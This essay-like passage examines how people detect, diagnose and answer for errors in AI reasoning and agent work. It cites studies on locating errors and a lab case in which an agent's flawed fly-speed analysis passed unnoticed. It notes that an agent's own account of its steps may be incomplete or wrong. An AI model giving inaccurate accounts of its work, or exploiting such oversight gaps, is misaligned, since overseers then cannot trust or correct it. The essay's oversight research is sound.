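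Knowing the kind of error may help more than knowing where it is. *MMErroR* (2026) is a test whose questions involve images, each with a line of reasoning that contains one error. The errors are of four kinds: misreading the picture, misapplying knowledge, reasoning badly and misunderstanding the question. Five models answered 200 of the questions with different amounts of help. These are the results for three of them.

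| What the model received | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 81.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| The question and the flawed reasoning | 82.5% | 80.5% | 74.0% |
| The same, with the wrong step marked | 84.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| The flawed reasoning and the kind of error | 90.5% | 89.5% | 76.5% |

Marking the step helped each of these models answer only three more questions out of 200, which could be chance. Telling the two stronger models the kind of error helped them far more, perhaps because being told they had misread the picture also told them where to look. But the models only had to answer the question, and the location of an error may matter more when repairing a long argument. The weaker model gained little from either kind of help, which suggests that a diagnosis is useful only to someone who can act on it. When the reasoning is superhuman, the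 AI system that produced it may be better able to act on a diagnosis than any person.

People can locate errors well when the reasoning is short. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them pieces of AI reasoning that averaged fewer than four steps. Some pieces contained one planted error, and participants identified the faulty step or answered that there was no error. They found the faulty step 52% to 96% of the time, depending on how the reasoning was laid out, and reported errors in 8% to 21% of the pieces that had none.

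Plain step-by-step text did best on both measures. Participants most often preferred a layout in which the model states a plan and then carries it out, but that layout produced 57% correct locations and 19% false alarms. An institution that wants overseers to find errors should test its layouts, not just ask people which they like. But the participants could follow every step, so their results are weak evidence about how people would check a 300-page proof. To learn how much a bare alarm helps someone who has to repair the work, researchers would need to tell some people only that an error exists, tell others where it is, and compare their repairs.

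### Finding out what an agent did

Diagnosis is harder when an AI system acts as well as writes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes three ways of overseeing AI agents, which make plans and carry them out using software tools. People can audit an agent's work after it has finished, monitor the agent as it runs, or steer it beforehand through instructions and limits on what it may do.

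One study looked at a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the mistake only when it reviewed the steps. An overseer who saw only the final numbers would have had no reason to suspect an error.

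Monitoring in the laboratory seemed closer to detecting errors than diagnosing them. The lead researcher glanced at a graph of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase as it walks. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong, but the graph doesn't show what. Unlike the overseer, he could say why the graph worried him. The graph could also look fine when the analysis was wrong. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame without visibly changing the graph.

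Steering an agent depends on diagnosing the error. Once the team knew about the single fly, it could have told the next agent to calculate each fly's average separately. An overseer who only felt that the analysis was wrong would not have known what instructions to give.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about an agent, can observe what it does and have real control over it. They write that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. An overseer with calibrated intuition but no understanding has some idea of when to pause, but not of what the agent has done. This matters less when the output is a finished manuscript, which can wait, than when an agent has already changed files or data and somebody has to know what to undo.

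Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, so it shows how agents' mistakes can go unnoticed but not how often this happens. One study they cite gives a sense of how much work diagnosis takes. In it, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, more than 7,000 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

### Dividing the diagnosis

The overseer's defenders can reply that she need only detect flaws, which other people or tools could then locate and identify. Engineers already build machines that divide the work this way. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) describes a detector that monitors a system while it runs normally. Only when the detector reports a fault does a switch hand over to a separate component, which issues commands to the system to find out what type of fault has occurred.

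A person who takes over from the overseer could do more than reread the text that alarmed her. He could try a simple special case, or ask the AI system to change one assumption and see whether the conclusion changes as it should. Software could help him choose where to look. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* uses a detector to shortlist five suspect steps and then looks for the origin of the error among them. Tyen and colleagues estimated that, on most of their puzzles, a tool has to name the right step about 60% to 70% of the time before reworking from that step does more good than harm.

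The tests have to distinguish one flaw from another. If two different mistakes would make a simple case fail in the same way, the overseer needs another test to tell which one occurred.

He also needs records of what the system did. Passi and Singh advise against relying on an agent's own explanation of its steps, which may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to spot. They want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, rerun it, inspect its records and pass on concerns. Without such rules, the overseer might report a problem that nobody else has the authority to investigate.

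Separating detection from diagnosis works best when someone who could not have found the flaw can confirm it. A person who cannot follow the rest of the proof may still be able to check that step 40 divides by a quantity that can be zero. It then no longer matters that the overseer could not explain her alarm, because the case against the piece rests on step 40. Requiring this confirmation also protects the 49 sound pieces, since a person told to expect a flaw may persuade himself that he has found one.

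If he searches the 65 flagged pieces and finds 70% of the flaws, he will locate about 11 of the 16. A flagged piece has about a 25% chance of being flawed before his search and about a 9% chance after a fruitless one. That is still more than four times the usual rate, so failing to find a flaw does not clear a piece. When the reasoning he is checking is superhuman, he will find far fewer flaws, so a fruitless search will lower the chance much less, and the institution will have to decide about most flagged pieces without a diagnosis.

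## Whether an unexplained veto can be held to account

If a search finds nothing wrong with a flagged piece of work, the overseer's alarm may be the only thing that counts against it. If she then vetoes the work, she cannot give the reasons many people think she should give. But courts, airlines and factories already act on some decisions that nobody has to explain, and rely on other safeguards instead.

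### Juries

An English jury can send a man to prison for life without giving reasons, and the law forbids jurors to disclose how they reached their verdict. Governments that defend the practice argue that secrecy lets jurors speak frankly, and that ordinary citizens give the verdict its legitimacy. In Belgium, the foreman used to read out an instruction before the jury deliberated. It said that jurors did not have to explain how they reached their conviction and had to answer only one question: "Are you inwardly convinced?" An overseer who is alarmed by an AI's action but can't explain why could answer the same question.

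The European Court of Human Rights considered Belgium's jury system in Taxquet v. Belgium (2010). Richard Taxquet was one of eight people tried together over the murder of a politician and the attempted murder of the politician's partner. After a trial of more than two months, the jury answered 32 questions. Only four were about Taxquet, and they used the same wording for every defendant. The jury answered yes to all four. He could not tell which evidence had persuaded the jurors, or whether they had relied on an anonymous witness he had never been able to question.

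The judges unanimously found his trial unfair, but they did not require juries to give reasons. They held that the accused and the public must be able to understand a verdict, and that other safeguards can make this possible:

- The judge can direct the jury on the law and the evidence.
- The judge can put precise questions to the jury, so that the answers show what it decided.
- The accused may be able to appeal.

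In an earlier French case, the answers to 768 detailed questions had made up for the lack of reasons. The four questions in Taxquet's case were too vague, and he had no ordinary appeal.

An institution could also ask an overseer precise questions, such as whether her unease began before page 50, whether it concerned the argument or the writing, and whether she would expect the conclusion to hold after a repair. The team would learn much more from her answers than from a veto alone, provided she can answer better than chance, which the institution would have to test.

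In December 2009, after a smaller panel of the court had ruled for Taxquet but before the final judgment, Belgium passed a law requiring the main reasons for a jury's verdict. The law took effect the following month. Professional judges help to write the reasons, although they take no part in the jury's deliberations. Judge Sverre Erik Jebens, who agreed that the trial was unfair, doubted that such reasons would reflect what the jurors thought. Similarly, if a manager wrote up an overseer's veto for her, the stated reasons might not reflect what she thought.

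Lawyers still dispute how much an accused person must understand about a verdict. A law-review article summarised by the ECHR Blog (2011) argues that Taxquet may threaten unexplained verdicts more than it first appears. Geneviève Lhermitte, a Belgian mother who had killed her five children, later complained that a jury had not explained why it held her responsible when psychiatrists thought she could not control her actions. The European Court of Human Rights reheard *Case of Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2015) on referral in 2016 and ruled against her by ten votes to seven.

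### Peremptory challenges

American lawyers can remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. In a federal trial for a serious crime that does not carry the death penalty, the prosecution usually has six of these peremptory challenges and the defence has ten. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defended the practice by pointing to the "sudden impressions and unaccountable prejudices" that people form from someone's looks and gestures. He thought a defendant should not have to face a juror he disliked, even if he could not say why.

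The cap limits the damage, and another juror replaces the one who was struck. A cap would also make an overseer more selective if she could rank her alarms. With only twenty unexplained vetoes per thousand pieces, she would use them on the pieces that worried her most, where her alarms are most likely to be right.

In Batson v. Kentucky (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor may not remove potential jurors because of their race. The prosecutor in the case had removed all four Black people from the jury pool, and an all-white jury had convicted James Batson, who was Black, of burglary. Under the ruling, a prosecutor must explain a removal only if the circumstances suggest that it was based on race. He must then give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

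An institution could adopt the same rule for overseers, but it would face the same difficulty. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the decision but warned that prosecutors could easily make up neutral reasons and might not recognise their own prejudice. In Purkett v. Elem (1995), a prosecutor said he had removed a man for his long hair and beard, and the Court held that a reason need not be persuasive, or even plausible, to meet the requirement to offer one. Washington State tightened its rule in 2018. A lawyer there who cites a juror's body language or lack of eye contact as a reason for removal must have the judge or the opposing lawyer confirm the behaviour. England had abolished peremptory challenges in 1988, and Arizona did so in 2022.

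### Stops that need no excuse

A pilot who dislikes how a landing is going can call a go-around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing and trying again. At many airlines either pilot can call for one, the pilot who is flying must comply, and neither faces discipline for it. The airline can study the flight data afterwards, when the aircraft is safe. Asking for a justification during the descent would take seconds the crew needs.

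Even so, pilots rarely use this freedom. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandoned only about 3% of landing approaches that were unstable by industry standards. Like the nurses who worried but did not call, pilots may need more than a rule that protects them. A go-around also carries some risk, because the crew has to change the aircraft's speed, direction and configuration close to the ground.

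Workers have a slightly narrower right to halt dangerous work. In 1974 two maintenance men at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death twelve days earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled against Whirlpool, upholding a regulation that protects workers who refuse work because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no safer alternative.

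"Reasonably" implies that a worker can point to something, as these men could. Ontario handles the question in stages. A worker who has reason to believe that a job is dangerous can refuse it. The employer must then investigate with a safety representative present, and a government inspector decides if they still disagree. The worker must meet a higher standard only if the refusal continues, after other people have had a chance to find the danger.

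### The police hunch

In Terry v. Ohio (1968), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who stops somebody in the street must be able to justify the stop with "specific and articulable facts", and that a hunch is not enough.

Terry v. Ohio began with something much like an overseer's alarm. Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with decades of experience, noticed two men on a street corner and later could not say exactly what had drawn his eye to them. From a distance, he watched them take turns walking past the same shop and peering in the window, about a dozen times in all, and then meet a third man. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery, approached them and found a pistol in John Terry's coat. The Supreme Court upheld the search because, by the time he searched Terry, McFadden could describe what he had seen.

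McFadden's hunch was therefore good enough to justify watching the men but not searching them. Watching did them no harm, and it gave him facts that a judge could assess. An overseer's alarm can also lead to such facts if someone examines the flagged piece before the alarm harms anyone. McFadden's method fails when superhuman reasoning is too hard for people to examine, because they then find no facts comparable to a man returning to the same window.

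### What the tolerated decisions have in common

It seems plausible that institutions accept an unexplained decision when it is cautious, reversible, shared among several people or open to review, though the cases fit this pattern only roughly.

| Decision without reasons | Cautious? | Reversible? | Shared? | Reviewable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury convicts | No | Only partly | Yes | Yes, where there is an appeal |
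| Jury acquits | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Lawyer removes a juror | Partly | Not for that trial | No | If discrimination seems likely |
| Pilot abandons a landing | Yes | Yes | No | Afterwards |
| Worker halts a job | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Officer stops someone on a hunch | No | No | No | Rarely |

The police hunch has none of the four features, and courts reject it. Peremptory challenges have them only weakly, and are the practice that courts and legislatures have most often restricted or abolished. A jury's conviction is the hardest case to explain, because it can imprison an innocent person for years. The jury system compensates with a public trial, a judge's directions and, in England, the agreement of at least ten of twelve jurors.

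These are only a few examples, and others do not fit the pattern. American consular officers can refuse a visa with little explanation, and courts rarely review their decisions. The applicant may lose a job or a year with his family. An institution may tolerate unexplained decisions because the people they harm have little power to object, so a practice's survival does not show that it is fair.

The cases also differ in who answers for the decision. Nobody questions individual jurors, so the judge and the appeal court must ensure that the trial was fair. An airline answers for its go-around policy, and a police officer answers for the facts he acted on. When an overseer cannot explain a veto, her institution should be able to say who answers for it.

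### Where an AI veto falls

An overseer who holds a piece until a colleague has looked at it is much like a pilot who goes around. If her veto is final, it is closer to a peremptory challenge. At the benefits agency, the veto singles out one man for a loss, so it is most like the police hunch, although nobody searches him and he may be able to appeal.

Rejecting an AI system's work is cautious only if doing without it is safe. A pilot who abandons a landing normally has enough fuel to try again. But suppose an AI system recommends a new dose of a drug for newborns, based on reasoning no doctor can follow, and an overseer blocks the change. If the reasoning was sound, babies will keep receiving a worse dose.

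The harm from a wrongly blocked output is also harder to see than the harm from a wrongly approved one. If an overseer approves a flawed dose, there are harmed patients and records for an inquiry to examine, but if she blocks a sound one, nobody knows which patients it would have helped. Critics of drug regulators have long complained that officials fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one.

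A fair score has to count both mistakes. Suppose a missed flaw costs ten points and a wrongly blocked piece costs one. These are the scores for a batch of 1,000 pieces with 20 flaws, where lower is better:

| Reviewer | Flaws missed | Sound pieces blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer | 4 | 49 | 89 |
| Someone who passes everything | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Someone who blocks 65 pieces at random | About 19 | About 64 | About 251 |
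| Someone who blocks everything | 0 | 980 | 980 |

If an overseer's employer counted only the flaws she missed, she would do best by blocking everything. The relative weight given to missed flaws and wrongly blocked work therefore matters a great deal, and the overseer should not choose it herself. The people who would have benefited from the blocked work should have some say.

### Bias and self-interest

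The most serious objection is that an unexplained veto can hide a bad motive. An overseer might distrust claimants with foreign names without knowing it, or she might knowingly block a rival's manuscript because she has a paper on the same problem. In either case she can say the claim or manuscript felt wrong, and nobody can prove otherwise.

Her defenders can reply that reviewers can detect unequal treatment across many vetoes even when they can't detect it in one. Suppose the benefits agency reviews 500 claims from each of two districts, and she vetoes 45 from one district and 20 from the other. If she treated the districts alike and their claims were similar, chance would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one in 500 such batches.

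American courts have relied on patterns across many decisions as evidence. In Flowers v. Mississippi (2019), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction partly because the state had tried to remove 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have challenged over six trials of the same man. In 2013 a federal judge, Shira Scheindlin, examined 4.4 million police stops in New York. Officers had recorded grounds for the stops, often by ticking boxes on a form, and many individual forms looked acceptable. But overall, only about 12% of the stops led to an arrest or a summons, and only about 1.5% of the searches for weapons found one.

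But a gap between districts doesn't prove bias, because one district may send in more flawed claims. The agency can check what happened to the vetoed claims. If 16% of her vetoes were correct in one district and 45% in the other, she may be requiring less evidence to veto claims from the first. But these rates can also differ when she applies the same standard to both districts. Suppose she vetoes any claim that she thinks has at least a 25% chance of being flawed. In one district, all the vetoed claims have a 25% chance. In the other, half have a 25% chance and half are obvious frauds with an 85% chance. Her vetoes will be right 25% of the time in the first district and 55% in the second. The experiment with matched claims that differ only in the claimant's name avoids this problem.

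Small groups are harder to protect. If only 50 claimants belong to a minority and she vetoes their claims at twice her usual rate, she will reject six or seven of them on average. But an unbiased overseer would reject six or more about one time in ten, so the agency may need several batches to tell whether she is biased.

It also matters who has to count the vetoes. Before Batson, the Supreme Court's decision in Swain v. Alabama (1965) in effect required a defendant to show that a prosecutor had removed Black jurors in case after case. Few defendants could get the records, and the Court in Batson called this a "crippling burden of proof". A refused claimant is no better able to study thousands of vetoes, so the agency has to keep the records, and someone independent should be able to see them.

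If there are several overseers, the agency can assign the work to them at random. If most of them flag about 65 pieces in 1,000, chance will move that figure by about eight either way, so the agency should investigate an overseer who flags 110. She may be biased, or she may be better than the others at noticing flaws.

None of this will catch an overseer who blocks one rival's manuscript a year, because a single veto doesn't show a pattern. The remedies have to come earlier. The institution can remove authors' names, ask overseers to declare their interests, and have a second person confirm any final veto. A review board can also question her about a single veto, including whether she knew who wrote the manuscript, but her answers would not tell a refused claimant what was wrong with his claim.

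Auditing also does little for him if the problem turns up later, because the agency might retrain her and never reopen his case. If an audit finds bias, the agency should therefore review the vetoes it covers again.

### Answering for results

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people have to justify how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for how it turned out. An overseer who cannot explain her alarms can answer for her results much more easily than for her process, so it matters which kind of accountability produces better judgments.

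For a long time researchers mostly favoured process accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under particular conditions. It helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment, and when they don't know that audience's views. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they decided. This complicates the advice to record an overseer's alarm before asking for her reasons. She should know from the start that someone will ask for them, and her interviewer should not reveal an opinion.

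Later experiments suggest that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people predicted an outcome from several cues. Process accountability improved judgments where each cue added a fixed amount to the answer. It did not improve them where the effect of one cue depended on another, because people seemed to judge those cases by their resemblance to remembered ones. The overseer's alarms may well depend on cues that interact in this way, as the experienced nurses' worries did when they responded to combinations of signs that were harmless separately.

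Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested whether having to justify judgments would make them worse in such tasks. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from pictures that varied in four features, such as leg length. Each person made 250 practice judgments, and one group had to justify 20 of theirs, at unpredictable moments, well enough for a stranger to make the same estimate.

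In a final test on new bugs, the average error was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale for people who had given justifications and 5.5 for people who had not. Results varied so much between people that, despite this small difference, the evidence was about five to one in favour of no effect. A second experiment, in which 110 people judged bugs whose features simply added up, found no benefit from justification either. The only clear effect was that people felt less confident about a judgment when they had just justified it.

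This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to ask overseers for reasons, since it conflicts with the fear that explaining a judgment makes it worse. But the participants were beginners on an artificial task, while the drinkers who became less accurate after describing a wine had years of practice. The loss of confidence could also matter in oversight. If a colleague decides which alarms to investigate by how confident the overseer is, asking her for reasons first might lower the priority of a good alarm.

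The largest test took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, had 1,850 people forecast political and economic events over ten months in 2014 and 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to one of three arrangements after giving them the same training:

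- The outcome group received scores for accuracy alone.
- The process group received scores for following good practice, based partly on what they did (such as updating forecasts and citing sources) and partly on other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.
- The hybrid group received scores for both, with equal weight.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33, and the gap between the outcome and process groups grew during the tournament. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members were not randomly assigned with the rest, so that comparison is weaker. Among individual forecasters, the differences were small, and the hybrid group did about as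 well as the outcome group.

The process group's explanations were more persuasive. Other forecasters changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading them, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the outcome group. But the changes improved accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. Explanations are valuable because they spread information, but the more convincing ones did not come from better forecasts.

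These results support judging an overseer by her record, perhaps with some credit for writing down what she noticed. But the forecasters had an advantage she lacks, because every question had a definite answer that they learned within months. With only 20 flaws in a batch, luck also strongly affects her results. Two overseers who both catch 80% of flaws in the long run will differ by four or more catches in about one batch in six. An institution that rewarded whichever of them caught more in each batch would be rewarding luck, and an overseer who knew this might reasonably resent it.

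### Whether overseers feel responsible

An institution can hold an overseer to account only if the decision is really hers, and software that helps her decide can make it less so. In *Don't blame me* (February 2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. The drone met ten critical situations, such as bad weather, and each time the screen showed six possible actions. An AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. They had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject all of them.

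The AI was always right in the first nine situations. In the last one, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had been responsible for it. Those with a single option felt much less responsible than the others, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Ratings did not differ significantly between people with two, four or six options. Yet the single option was best for safety, since people who had it made better and faster decisions in the first nine situations.

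The study measured how responsible participants felt, and an investigator might assign the blame differently. People who had a choice felt responsible for the last crash even though no other action could have prevented it, so feeling responsible is poor evidence of being responsible. The participants were also volunteers who did not risk losing a drone of their own.

Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, and Faas and colleagues suggest that this was because rejecting did nothing to help the drone. The overseer of finished manuscripts can only pass a piece or stop it, but stopping it works. An overseer whose software had already marked a piece "reject", and who had no time or authority to disagree, would be in the same position as the participants given one option. If the piece was sound, the agency might blame her for the software's decision. A record of what the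 software recommended, and of whether she raised her alarm before or after seeing it, would help a review board decide whom to question.
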